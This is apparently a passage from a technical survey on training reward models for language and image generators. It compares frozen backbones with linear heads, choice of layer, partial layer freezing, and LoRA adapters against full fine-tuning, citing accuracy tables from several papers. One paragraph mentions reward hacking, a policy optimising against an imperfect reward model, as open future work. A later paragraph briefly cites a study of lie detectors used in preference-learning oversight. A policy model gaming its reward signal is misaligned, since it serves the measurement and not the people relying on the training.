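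This is the best evidence that head-only training can match an adapter on a language model not previously trained as a reward model. It is weaker evidence about human preferences, because a reward model's judgements may be simpler and more consistent than people's. Error rates of 40% and 45% are also extreme; Ouyang and colleagues' labelers disagreed with one another about 27% of the time.

Training on saved embeddings is also faster. With 10,000 samples, the small network trained in 28 seconds on a CPU, not counting the single pass that produces the embeddings, while the LoRA model took 79 minutes on a GPU. Sun and colleagues trained and tested 12,000 small models in less than a day without a GPU. This speed makes it practical to repeat every comparison over many seeds, which few studies of full fine-tuning do. If the policy's own hidden states serve as the embeddings, scoring a response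 also doesn't require a second large model.

### Backbones that had already been reward models

Two well-known language reward models use frozen features and score much higher than the frozen models described so far. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, which fits a linear head to predict 19 ratings, such as helpfulness and correctness, from the last hidden state of an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 backbone. A small gating network then weights the ratings according to the prompt. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) kept this design but predicted several quantiles of each rating, so the model returns a range of plausible scores instead of one.

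In both cases the backbone came from an earlier Llama-3 reward model, already trained on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The table gives the scores, in percent, of that model and its two successors on RewardBench, a standard test for language reward models. The averages cover the four categories shown.

| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
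| Original Bradley-Terry reward model | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 84.7 |
| ArmoRM | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 90.8 |
| Quantile model | 97.2 | 78.5 | 91.1 | 98.0 | 91.2 |

New heads added more than six points on average, mostly in Chat Hard and Reasoning. This is good evidence that a trained reward model's features hold more information than its original head uses, but not that pretraining alone provides such features. The new heads also learned from new data, which for ArmoRM meant ratings from eight datasets and preferences from ten. Neither paper trained the backbone further on the same data, so we can't tell how much accuracy was lost by freezing it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) likewise starts from a trained reward model when it updates only the head during reinforcement learning.

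The main model in *Multi-Head ProbeRM* also starts from an adapted backbone, but the paper includes a version with an unadapted one. Wang and colleagues had two AI models, GPT-6.1-Sol and DeepSeek-4.1-flash, rate every response in 9,400 training pairs from 1 to 5 on five qualities. They fitted linear heads to the average ratings, once on Qwen3 as released and once on Qwen3 after LoRA training as a reward model. The table gives the average score on four benchmarks, in percent.

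| Backbone | Head | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted with LoRA on 95,017 pairs | Original reward head | 61.3 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3 as released, frozen | Five linear heads fitted to AI ratings | 64.7 | 66.0 |
| Adapted with LoRA, then frozen | Five linear heads fitted to AI ratings | 66.0 | 68.1 |

Adapting the backbone first added 1.3 points on the smaller model and 2.1 on the larger. Given the sizes of the four benchmarks, the standard error of each difference is roughly 1 point, so the benefit is probably real but small. The heads on the unadapted backbone scored about 3.5 points higher than the LoRA reward model while training on a tenth as many pairs.

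Most of that advantage probably comes from the labels. Accuracy ratings of 4 and 2 give the head much more information than a record of which response won. Splitting the score into five qualities explains little of the advantage, because a single head that predicts the average rating did nearly as well as five (65.9% against 67.0% on the adapted backbones). Wang and colleagues didn't train the backbone on the ratings, which might have worked better still. Even so, these results give a builder who can afford ratings for a few thousand responses a good reason to try a head on a frozen model before training on a much larger set of plain preferences.

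The "unadapted" backbones, Gemma-2B-it and the Qwen3 models, had all already been through instruction tuning, which teaches a model to produce the kind of answer people want. Their features may therefore separate good answers from bad ones better than those of a model trained only to continue web text.

### Which layer to read from

Reward heads normally read the last layer. This is a safe default when the backbone is trainable, because training can move useful information to whichever layer the head reads. A frozen backbone can't adapt this way, so the last layer may be a poor place to find that information. In a language model, the last hidden state goes straight to the unembedding matrix, so pretraining shapes it for choosing the next token. Information about the response as a whole may be easier to read a few layers earlier. Similarly, the last layers of an image generator prepare the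 next change to the noisy image.

*DiT-Reward* fitted a separate probe to individual layers of the frozen generator, numbered 0 to 37. Accuracy on HPDv3 rose from 58.7% at layer 0 to 72.0% at layer 24, about two thirds of the way up, and then declined. Combining features from two groups of layers raised accuracy only to 72.7%, so a single well-chosen layer provided most of the information the probes could use.

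Li and colleagues found the same in models that process images and text. The best layer was never the last, and how far it was from the end varied by model.

| Model | Layers | Best layer, counted down from the top |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 28 | 4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 36 | 6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 36 | 12 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64 | 12 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 40 | 12 |

For the 4B model, taking the reward head's input from six layers below the top instead of from the top layer raised accuracy on the five main categories of Multimodal RewardBench from 57.5% to 63.3%. But Li and colleagues had used that benchmark to choose the layer, which tends to inflate the gain. On VL-RewardBench, which they did not use to choose the layer, the overall gain was 2.1 points, close to what sampling error alone could produce. Accuracy there rose from 70.0% to 77.4% on the 749 pairs that test for hallucination, but the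 published totals imply that it fell from about 60% to 54% on the other 498, which cover general questions and reasoning. The best layer therefore seems to depend on what the reward model has to judge.

For some qualities, the choice of layer hardly matters. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) reports that a linear classifier could tell correct from incorrect solutions to mathematics problems with about 80% accuracy from any layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. However, the classifier judged solutions one at a time, so its accuracy may come partly from detecting hard problems, which doesn't help a reward model rank two solutions to the same problem.

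A reward head should work better on the last layer once the backbone has been trained as a reward model, and the evidence is consistent with this. On the adapted Qwen3 backbones in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, using only the last layer instead of six lowered performance by 0.8 points at 4B and 0.2 at 8B. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, tracks how the score gap between two responses builds up through the layers. In Skywork-Reward, a trained Llama-3.1 reward model, the gap reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the layers. In ArmoRM, it reached half earlier, and the depth varied more from pair to pair.

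Yang and colleagues' frozen Gemma model used only the last layer. In Li and colleagues' tests, the best layer beat the last by 3 to 7 points. If Gemma behaves similarly, a better layer could close the 3.9-point gap at 8,000 pairs, but probably not the 8.3-point gap at 400,000.

Searching for the best layer takes little compute, since one pass over the data can save the hidden states from every layer. But the results can be misleading. In Li and colleagues' quick tests on saved states, reading only the last token did better than averaging over the response for three of the four Qwen3-VL models. In the one full training run that compared the two methods, reading only the last token scored 7.5 points lower. They recommend using such tests only to rank layers within one model. A builder should then fully train the two or three best candidates and compare them on pairs not used in the search.

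## What happens when some layers are frozen and the rest are trained?

Partial freezing is meant to keep the useful part of a pretrained backbone and retrain the part least suited to the new task. Builders usually freeze the lower layers and train the upper ones, which fits the finding that a reward head on a frozen backbone usually works best when it reads from a layer below the top.

The best number of layers to freeze is harder to determine. Developers of two well-known reward models searched for it, but they published only the best settings, not the accuracy of the alternatives.

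### ImageReward

The best-known case is *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a model that scores images generated from text prompts. Annotators ranked between four and nine images for each of 8,878 prompts written by real users, which gave 136,892 preference pairs. The backbone is BLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions. Its 24-layer image encoder turns the image into a set of vectors. Its 12-layer text encoder processes the prompt and uses cross-attention in every layer to draw on the image vectors. A small network then turns the result into a score, and the whole model trains on the Bradley-Terry loss.

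Xu and colleagues found that their reward model converged quickly and then overfitted, and that freezing some of its layers improved it. They tried different learning rates, batch sizes and shares of frozen layers, and chose a learning rate of 0.00001, a batch size of 64 and 70% of layers frozen. The resulting model agreed with the human choice on 65.14% of 6,399 test pairs, compared with 57.76% for BLIP's own measure of how well an image matches a text, which involved no preference training.

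Nobody outside the project can tell how much of that 7.4-point gain came from freezing. Xu and colleagues write that freezing "helps a lot", but they report no accuracy for any other share of frozen layers, and their NeurIPS slides list only the chosen settings. They do report that accuracy fell by 2.2 points when they replaced BLIP with CLIP as the backbone, and by 2.1 points when they cut the training set from 8,000 prompts to 1,000.

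The second figure is small for a model that overfits easily. With an eighth of the prompts, ImageReward still reached 63.07%, so most of its advantage over plain BLIP came from the first thousand prompts. Theory suggests that the best share of layers to freeze should rise as the data shrink. A table of accuracy by both frozen share and data size would test this directly, but the paper reports accuracy by data size only.

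Freezing 70% of the layers may also be only one of several choices that work about equally well. Xu and colleagues picked their settings on a validation set. With 8,000 prompts used for training and 466 for testing, at most 412 were left for validation, or about 6,400 pairs. An accuracy of 65% measured on that many independent pairs has a standard error of 0.6 points, and the actual error is larger because pairs from the same prompt share images. Two settings whose accuracies differ by less than a point would therefore be hard to tell apart.

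There are two likely reasons the model overfitted, and both have remedies besides freezing. One is noise in the labels. When Xu and colleagues checked another 40 prompts, two annotators agreed on 65.3% of pairs, the same rate at which the finished model agreed with an annotator. A model that fits its training labels much more closely than that is probably memorising them.

The other is overlap between the pairs. Each prompt supplied about 15 pairs, which corresponds to roughly six images. If the pairs are shuffled, the model sees each image about five times in a single pass over the data. Ouyang and colleagues had the same problem with InstructGPT, where one pass over shuffled comparisons caused overfitting. They solved it by processing all the comparisons for a prompt together, without freezing anything. Xu and colleagues don't discuss that solution, though they suggest that adapters might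 work better than freezing layers.

Xu and colleagues can't have frozen layers mainly to save memory. BLIP at this size has about 445 million weights, so full fine-tuning needs about 7 gigabytes for weights, gradients and optimizer state, and they trained on four GPUs with 40 gigabytes each. ImageReward is therefore a case of developers freezing layers because they found that it made the reward model more accurate, though the size of the effect is unknown.

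### Which layers the code freezes

The training code released with ImageReward takes the frozen share as one number and applies it to both encoders, multiplying it by each encoder's number of layers and rounding down. A share of 0.7 therefore freezes 16 of the 24 image layers and 8 of the 12 text layers, which is two thirds of each encoder's layers.

The code then freezes each encoder's weight arrays in order, starting at the input, and stops when it reaches an array from the next layer up. Because it freezes each array before checking its name, it also freezes the first array of that next layer, which makes little practical difference. The input embeddings come before the first layer, so they are frozen too.

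This leaves the top eight image layers, the top four text layers and the head to train. They hold about 140 million weights, which is about a third of the number trainable without freezing but still more than a thousand for each training pair. That is enough to memorise the data, so if freezing reduced overfitting, a plausible reason is that the fixed lower layers limited which features the upper layers could build.

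The text encoder's cross-attention is part of its layers, so freezing the lower eight also fixes how those layers use the image. Only the top four can learn to extract different information from it.

### A lower share in HPS v2

HPS v2, another image reward model from 2023, froze much less of its backbone, a large CLIP model with 32 image layers and 24 text layers. It trained the last 20 image layers and the last 11 text layers, leaving 38% of the image layers and 54% of the text layers frozen. A little over half of all the weights were trained, nearly four times as many as in ImageReward.

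On ImageReward's test set, HPS v2 scored 65.7% and ImageReward 65.1%, a gap of about one standard error. The fully trained *DiT-Reward* reached 67.0% on human preferences from the same collection. These three results don't favour freezing any particular share of the backbone, but they are weak evidence because the models also differ in backbone and training data. HPS v2 was trained on 798,000 human choices, almost six times as many as ImageReward. It also had a smaller share of its backbone frozen, as theory would predict for a model with more data, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

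Both models may also have kept a harmful bias from pretraining. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-Quality Image Generation* reports that reward models fine-tuned from CLIP and BLIP give low scores to richly detailed images that people like, possibly because these backbones learned to match images with captions. A caption mentions only part of what a detailed image contains, so the extra detail can make the match look worse. To correct this, the paper introduces a new score for how much of the text the image represents and a second model that rates quality from the image alone. It isn't known whether training more layers would have removed the bias. The preference data would have to contain enough pairs in which people preferred the more detailed image.

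### Different shares for different tasks

For each task, Pan searched separately for the number of layers to freeze, the learning rate, the wording of the instruction, and whether to use DoRA and at what rank. The TinyRM models start from ModernBERT, a language model pretrained to fill in missing words. Its base version has 150 million weights in 22 layers, and its large version has 400 million in 28. Pan trained specialists for chat, reasoning and safety at both sizes, and one large model on all three tasks together.

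The table shows the winning settings and the accuracy on RewardBench, in percent. Only the reasoning specialists used DoRA.

| Model | Task | Training pairs | Learning rate | Layers frozen | Share frozen | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Chat | 183,000 | 0.000079 | 26 of 28 | 93% | 78.8 |
| Large | Reasoning | 55,000 | 0.000023 | 12 of 28 | 43% | 91.2 |
| Large | Safety | 42,000 | 0.000058 | 7 of 28 | 25% | 89.3 |
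| Large | All tasks | 279,000 | 0.000094 | 5 of 28 | 18% | 75.6 |
| Base | Chat | 183,000 | 0.000076 | 2 of 22 | 9% | 73.5 |
| Base | Reasoning | 55,000 | 0.000084 | 17 of 22 | 77% | 83.3 |
| Base | Safety | 42,000 | 0.000015 | 12 of 22 | 55% | 78.4 |

Chat has the most frozen layers of any task in the large model and the fewest in the base model, although both models trained on the same pairs. This is evidence against each task having its own best share of layers to freeze, because the tasks should then rank in the same order at both sizes. The amount of data doesn't explain the numbers either, since chat had more than three times as many pairs as reasoning.

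Small and large backbones may need different treatment, perhaps because the large model already had usable features for chat while the base model had to learn them. But the numbers of frozen layers in the winning runs would look just as erratic if they hardly affected accuracy, because the learning rate, the instruction or chance would then determine which run won. Pan's Bayesian search makes this harder to rule out, because it uses earlier results to pick each new set of settings and so concentrates on regions that looked good early. It finds one good model efficiently, but it doesn't vary the number of frozen layers while holding everything else fixed. Pan left that comparison to future work and doesn't say which data were used to choose the winner.

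Changing how many layers are frozen may not make up for missing features. Pan raised chat accuracy from 78.8% to 83.9% by first training on one pass of ordinary conversations, with no preference labels, which suggests that the pretrained features lacked something about conversation. Preference training with 26 of 28 layers frozen could hardly have supplied it, but the sweep evidently found nothing better with more layers trainable. The missing features may be easier to learn from conversations than from preference pairs, most of which, for chat, came from a single dataset.

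### DoRA and the reasoning specialists

In LoRA, the added product BA can change both the length and the direction of each column of a frozen matrix W₀ at once. DoRA (weight-decomposed low-rank adaptation) separates the two:

W = m · (W₀ + BA) / ‖W₀ + BA‖

The double bars stand for the length of each column, and m holds one trainable length per column, initialized to the column lengths of W₀. Suppose a column of W₀ is (3, 4), which has length 5, and BA adds another (3, 4). With LoRA, the column becomes (6, 8). With DoRA, it stays at (3, 4) because its direction hasn't changed and m still sets its length to 5, so the column gets longer only if training changes m.

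Pan reports that DoRA gave significant gains over ordinary fine-tuning on reasoning, and takes this as a sign that small models have reasoning abilities that light training can bring out. The paper doesn't give the accuracy of a reasoning specialist trained without DoRA, so readers can't judge the size of the gain. The training also wasn't especially light. Pan used rank 128, so for a square matrix as wide as ModernBERT-large's hidden states (1,024), A and B together hold 262,144 weights, a quarter as many as the matrix itself. For the base version, the fraction is a third.

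The large reasoning specialist scored 91.2%, slightly above the 90.6% of Llama3-SteerLM-RM, a reward model with 70 billion weights, but the two were tested differently. RewardBench normally has a reward model score each response without seeing the other. Pan's models read both responses together, labelled as choice 0 and choice 1, and fill in the number of the better one. A model that sees both can compare them line by line, which should help most when one of two similar solutions contains an error. Pan acknowledges that the scores aren't directly comparable, but argues that many practical uses could also present both responses together.

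This format also means that TinyRM doesn't produce the individual response scores that most RLHF methods need. TinyRM fills in the blank with ModernBERT's existing word-prediction layer, so training doesn't start with a random head, and the feature distortion that Kumar and colleagues trace to random heads should be weaker. Pan also tried the usual design, with a new classification head on ModernBERT, and it performed worse. This fits the distortion explanation, but a familiar task format could also help for other reasons.

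Pan's stated reason for freezing the lower layers, to preserve general language features, follows earlier work on text classification. Lee, Tang and Lin (2019) found in *What Would Elsa Do?* that training only the last quarter of the layers of BERT and RoBERTa gave about 90% of the quality of full fine-tuning. A loss of up to a tenth would be large for a reward model, whose useful accuracy range on noisy human preferences runs from 50% to perhaps 75%. The BERT and RoBERTa results support the idea that most adaptation happens in the upper layers, but they don't show that freezing the rest improves accuracy.

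### Freezing one component and training another

More recent image reward models, such as *HPSv3*, the successor to HPS v2, often start from vision-language models, which read images and text and answer in text. These backbones have an image encoder, a language model, and a connection between the two. Builders can freeze each component separately, and they appear to have made opposite choices for two prominent reward models.

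*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes a reward model for answers about images. Its language part came from Meta's text-only reward model, already trained on preference pairs. The image encoder and the cross-attention layers that connect it to the language part came from a vision model trained on instructions. Meta froze the language part and trained the rest. The report states that freezing the language part generally improved accuracy, especially when the reward model had to judge from its own knowledge or assess writing quality, but it gives no figures.

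Skywork-VL Reward (2025) started from the general vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, froze its image encoder, and trained the language model with a new reward head.

In both cases the builders froze the component that was closest to doing its final job. Llama 3's language part was already a finished reward model, and training it further on image pairs could have damaged its judgement of facts and prose, which those pairs may cover poorly. It lacked a way to use images in its judgements, and Meta trained the components that could supply one. In Skywork-VL Reward, the language model had the most to learn, because it had learned to write answers but not to score them. The frozen image encoder already represented images well enough for question answering.

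Llama 3's result therefore supports protecting a reward model that has already been trained, but it gives little reason to freeze a language model that has never learned from preferences. Li and colleagues' results favor training such models, since doing so beat a linear head on a fully frozen backbone.

*Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) builds LLaVA-Reward, a model that scores generated images, from Phi-3.5-vision. It trains a LoRA adapter of rank 128, the visual projector (the layers that pass image features to the language model) and a new value head, and freezes the other weights. The language model can therefore adapt only through the LoRA adapter, while the projector can change freely.

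The case for freezing the image encoder is probably weaker when the reward model judges the images themselves. Pretraining on photographs and captions rarely requires an encoder to register whether a hand has six fingers. Such faults matter to people, and ImageReward's annotators found misshapen or missing body parts in 21% of images on average across prompt categories. ImageReward and HPS v2 both trained the upper part of their image encoders, which could have let the encoders learn to detect these faults. The encoder has less to learn in a reward model that judges written answers about ordinary photographs.

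### Freezing for accuracy and freezing for memory

How much memory freezing saves depends on where the frozen component is in the network. The image encoder in Skywork-VL Reward is at the bottom, so the backward pass can stop at the language model if nothing below it trains. In Llama 3's reward model, the language layers are frozen but the image encoder beneath them is not, so gradients still have to pass through the frozen layers to reach it, much as they do with LoRA. Freezing therefore saved Meta the memory for the language layers' weight gradients and optimizer state, but little of the memory for their activations. This is consistent with the Llama 3 report's explanation that Meta froze the layers for accuracy.

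Some teams froze layers mainly to save memory. DeepMind's dialogue system Sparrow (2022) used one reward model for general preferences and another to detect broken rules. Both were built on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights in 80 layers. DeepMind froze the bottom 64 layers and trained the top 16. The policy and the reward models had the same frozen layers, so they could share a single copy of them.

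At 2 bytes per weight, separate copies of the policy and two reward models would take 420 gigabytes. One shared set of lower layers takes about 112 gigabytes and three sets of upper layers about 84, for a total of 196. Sharing works only if all the models freeze the same layers, so the builder can't freeze a different fraction of each. Sparrow shows that reward models with 80% of their layers frozen can be good enough to use in RLHF, but not that they are better than fully trained ones.

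Like ImageReward, the summarisation recipe in trlX, an open-source library for RLHF, froze 70% of its reward model's layers. The backbone is GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights in 28 layers, and the code trains only the top 8. This lowers the memory for weights, gradients and optimizer state from about 96 gigabytes to under 40, so they fit on one 80-gigabyte card. The 70% is a fixed value in an example script. ImageReward compared several shares and had memory to spare, so its choice is better evidence that freezing improved accuracy.

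## Do adapters match full fine-tuning?

When test pairs resemble the training pairs, a reward model trained with LoRA usually scores within about two points of a fully fine-tuned one. The main direct comparison is consistent with both no true gap and a gap of about one point in favour of full fine-tuning. Results on other tasks suggest that the gap depends more on which matrices have adapters and how carefully researchers tuned each method than on the adapters' rank.

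### Google's comparison

In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2024) compared adapters with full fine-tuning on six datasets. Their backbones were PaLM 2, a text model, in three sizes (XXS, XS and S), and Gemini Pro, which also reads images. They attached a LoRA adapter to every attention projection (the matrices a transformer uses to move information between tokens) and froze the backbone. The reward models' adapters had less than 0.1% as many weights as the backbone.

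The datasets cover harmless chatbot replies (42,000 comparisons), helpful answers on Reddit (385,563), summaries of Reddit posts (92,000), summaries of text-message conversations, actions on an Android phone, and answers to questions about images. For the message summaries, Sidahmed and colleagues reused the Reddit reward model. The phone reward model classifies single actions as right or wrong, so its accuracy isn't pairwise.

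The table shows accuracy in percent for PaLM 2 S, the largest of the three text models. The averages are over the four datasets shown.

| Training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Reddit summaries | Phone actions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 76.6 | 83.2 | 78.7 | 93.1 | 82.9 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 75.0 | 81.3 | 77.0 | 92.2 | 81.4 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 79.1 | 81.6 | 77.3 | 92.0 | 82.5 |
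| LoRA, rank 4 | 78.7 | 82.2 | 79.7 | 91.2 | 83.0 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 76.0 | 80.9 | 77.2 | 90.8 | 81.2 |

Sidahmed and colleagues conclude that LoRA matches full fine-tuning. Their headline figures are for rank 4, which has the best average of the four ranks. The other three trail full fine-tuning by 0.4 to 1.7 points. On helpfulness and phone actions, every adapter did worse than full fine-tuning, by 0.9 to 2.3 points. The helpfulness test split has 18,409 pairs. If the team used all of them, the standard error of a gap between two models is at most 0.4 points, so the choice of test pairs explains little of the helpfulness deficit. Gemini Pro's adapters also trailed by 0.6 to 1.2 points on image questions, at all five ranks from 1 to 32.

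The harmlessness column shows how noisy these figures can be. Accuracy rises from 76.0% at rank 1 to 79.1% at rank 8, then falls to 75.0% at rank 16. A rank-16 adapter can represent anything that a rank-8 adapter can, so the fall can't come from a lack of capacity. Overfitting is also unlikely, because full fine-tuning has over a thousand times as many trainable weights and reached 76.6%. The most likely explanation is variation of a few points between training runs and checkpoints. The paper gives one figure per setting with no repeated runs, so LoRA's two-point lead at rank 4 is not evidence that it works better on harmlessness.

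The same noise also affects the paper's conclusion that LoRA falls slightly short of full fine-tuning on the smallest backbone and catches up on larger ones. The table shows LoRA's accuracy minus full fine-tuning's, in points, wherever the paper reports both.

| Backbone | Rank | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Reddit summaries | Phone actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XXS | 4 | – | −2.4 | −2.2 | +1.4 |
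| XS | 4 | – | −0.2 | −1.3 | +1.1 |
| S | 4 | +2.1 | −1.0 | +1.0 | −1.9 |
| XXS | 8 | −0.9 | −0.9 | – | +2.7 |
| XS | 8 | −0.2 | +0.6 | – | +0.6 |
| S | 8 | +2.5 | −1.6 | −1.4 | −1.1 |

The results on Reddit summaries fit the claim, but those on phone actions show the opposite pattern. There, on the smallest backbone, rank-8 LoRA reached 87.1% and full fine-tuning reached 84.4%. On helpfulness, rank-8 LoRA did worst on the largest backbone. These results don't establish a trend with backbone size.

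The study also trained policies with reinforcement learning, and LoRA policies did about as well as fully fine-tuned ones on the larger backbones. For each dataset, a single fixed reward model scored every policy. This makes the comparison between policies fair, but leaves open how reliable an adapter-trained reward model would be when a policy optimises against it. Sidahmed and colleagues list reward hacking and performance on unfamiliar test data as questions for future work.

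### A test with more seeds

The closest controlled comparison comes from safety classifiers, which, like reward models, produce a score from a new head on a pretrained backbone. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained models with 400 million weights to label prompts as safe or unsafe. They used 29,095 training prompts, rank-16 adapters on every linear layer, and 15 random seeds for each method.

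At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2.1 points on an encoder, which reads the whole text at once, and by 2.8 points on a decoder, which reads from left to right. When Alderete and colleagues tuned both methods' learning rates in the same way, on the encoder only, LoRA scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%. The 90% confidence interval for the difference ran from zero to 0.75 points in LoRA's favour, well inside the two-point margin they had set in advance for calling the methods equivalent.

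The variation across their seeds also helps explain Google's harmlessness figures. Before the search, the standard deviation of LoRA's accuracy was 2.0 points. Four runs with that much variation would typically span about 4 points, as Google's four ranks do. After the search, the standard deviation was only 0.65 points, which would give a span of about 1.3. Google had tuned its learning rates, so seeds may not account for the whole span.

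In another experiment, Alderete and colleagues trained the decoder to write its verdict as a word, followed by a one-sentence reason. LoRA gained 4.0 points over writing the verdict alone and matched full fine-tuning (82.7% versus 82.6%), although they had expected the longer target to be harder for a low-rank adapter and to widen the gap. Replacing the reason with an irrelevant sentence of the same length produced no gain. The adapter evidently had capacity that training on the safe or unsafe labels alone had not used. This is encouraging for people building AI judges that explain their preferences, though nobody has shown that the result holds for such judges.

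Earlier claims that adapters match full fine-tuning deserve some caution. Alderete and colleagues cite a 2022 re-examination by Chen and colleagues, which found that several of these claims relied on choosing the best checkpoint with the same data used for the reported score. With separate data for selection and reporting, and 10 to 20 seeds, LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples. Google's four LoRA ranks trail by 0.9 points on average, within that range.

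### Which matrices to adapt

Google adapted only the attention projections, which may explain some of that deficit. Most of a transformer's weights are in its MLP layers. In Thinking Machines' experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, adapters on the MLP layers alone did about as well as adapters everywhere. Attention-only adapters did clearly worse, even at rank 256, where they had slightly more trainable weights (0.25 billion) than MLP-only adapters at rank 128 (0.24 billion). The same ordering appeared on a small reasoning dataset and in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

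The neural tangent kernel, the first-order approximation of training described earlier, may explain this. In that approximation, a training step on one example changes the output on another in proportion to the dot product of their gradients. The layers with the most weights usually contribute most to that product. Adapters on all layers therefore start out learning much as full fine-tuning does, while adapters that skip the largest layers learn differently from the first step.

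A builder who wants to match full fine-tuning has good reason to adapt every linear layer, although Thinking Machines didn't train reward models and its supervised experiments measured how well models predict text. Hugging Face's *PEFT Integration*, a guide for a widely used training library, recommends adapting every linear layer for best performance, though this takes more memory. Many projects adapt only some of these layers. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) trains a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, from a 7-billion-weight mathematics model. It puts rank-32 adapters only on the query and value projections, two of the four attention matrices, and gives training efficiency as its reason for using LoRA.

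Google's batch size may also have put LoRA at a disadvantage. On 10,000 reasoning examples, Thinking Machines found that LoRA's performance fell more than full fine-tuning's as batches grew, and that a higher rank didn't help. The gap was small at 32 examples per batch. Google used 128 for most of its reward models, though LoRA may start to fall behind at a different batch size on preference pairs.

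### When low rank should matter

Full fine-tuning changes a weight matrix by some amount ΔW, and LoRA has to get by with a change BA of rank r. The smallest possible squared distance between the two is

min ‖ΔW − BA‖² = σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …

where σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the singular values of ΔW, which measure how strongly it acts along each of its main directions. If they are 4, 2, 1 and 1, their squares add up to 22, so a rank-1 adapter can reproduce 16/22, or 73%, of the change and a rank-2 adapter 91%. Real changes are spread out much more. Alderete and colleagues cite a finding by Biderman and colleagues (2024) that reproducing 90% of a typical full update took 10 to 100 times the usual adapter rank. But an adapter doesn't have to reproduce that update. Many different weight changes can give the same scores, especially for a model that outputs a single number.

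Low rank could also limit learning if the adapter can't store enough of the information in the training data. Thinking Machines found that low-rank adapters matched full fine-tuning at first but fell behind once the training data exceeded their capacity. It cites an estimate that networks can store about 2 bits per weight. At that rate, a rank-1 adapter on all layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which has about 3 million weights, could store roughly 6 million bits.

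This limit should rarely matter for an ordinary reward model. A label marking which of two responses won carries at most one bit, so even 800,000 pairs would fill less than a seventh of the rank-1 adapter. Low rank therefore offers little protection against memorising noisy labels, since the adapter has room for all of them. A judge trained to write critiques has more to store. At about one bit per token, 100,000 critiques of 200 tokens each contain up to 20 million bits, which would need at least rank 4 by the same calculation.

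Apart from the storage constraint, some tasks may need a more complicated change to the backbone than a low-rank adapter can make. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to carry out multi-step customer service procedures, and full fine-tuning beat LoRA on every measure. On insurance claims, its average lead on the judge's rating scale was 2.17 points over LoRA at rank 32 and 1.93 at rank 128. On technical support, the leads were 0.90 and 0.84. The insurance data had fewer than half as many conversations as the support data, so a larger training set doesn't explain the larger gap. The insurance procedures were more complex, which the paper gives as the cause. A reward model that checks whether an agent followed such a procedure might need similar changes to its backbone, whereas one that judges tone or clarity probably relies on features that pretraining already supplies.

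LoRA might plausibly do worse on small models, which may have fewer useful features and so need larger changes, but the evidence is mixed. Google's smallest policy won 48.4% of Reddit summary comparisons after full fine-tuning and 31.7% with LoRA, although the two methods did about equally well on harmlessness and helpfulness. The 400-million-weight encoder that Alderete and colleagues tuned did no worse with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

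### Memory and speed

Adapters save resources more reliably than they match the accuracy of full fine-tuning. Google's LoRA reward models used between 43% (harmlessness) and 74% (image questions) of the peak memory of full fine-tuning. Their training steps were 1.15 to 1.9 times as fast, and they needed about as many steps, so training took less time overall. The memory savings are smaller than the roughly eightfold reduction calculated earlier for weights, gradients and optimizer state, partly because LoRA still needs to store most of the activations.

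Skipping some of full fine-tuning's multiplications would by itself make LoRA at most 1.5 times as fast, but the reward models for harmlessness, Reddit summaries and phone actions sped up by more than that. The difference is probably because full fine-tuning also has to update every weight and exchange gradients between chips. Rank hardly affected memory or speed, because even the largest adapters had less than 1% as many weights as the backbone. Choosing rank 1 instead of 16 therefore saves almost no memory or time.

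In reinforcement learning, adapters reduced memory only to between 73% and 80% of what full fine-tuning used, and training ran 1.05 to 1.3 times as fast. The training loop also has to generate and score responses, which adapters don't speed up. Adapters can also save memory by letting the reward model and the policy share one frozen backbone, as Sparrow's models shared their frozen layers. Hugging Face's guide describes using one base model for the policy, the reward model, and the reference model that limits the policy's drift. With 8 billion weights at 2 bytes each, this takes 16 gigabytes plus the adapters, instead of 48 for three separate models. The policy and reward adapters must start from the same base weights, and Hugging Face warns that the feature is experimental.

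### High rank as a stand-in for full fine-tuning

Some recent work treats the question as largely settled. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* provides code for Thinking Machines' recommendations, including a rank-1 adapter for reinforcement learning. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) studied whether a lie detector can pick out the responses that most need an expensive, reliable labeller. They trained both reward models and policies with rank-256 adapters in place of full fine-tuning, assuming that such a high rank approximates it. They support this assumption with earlier work but don't test it on their own reward models.

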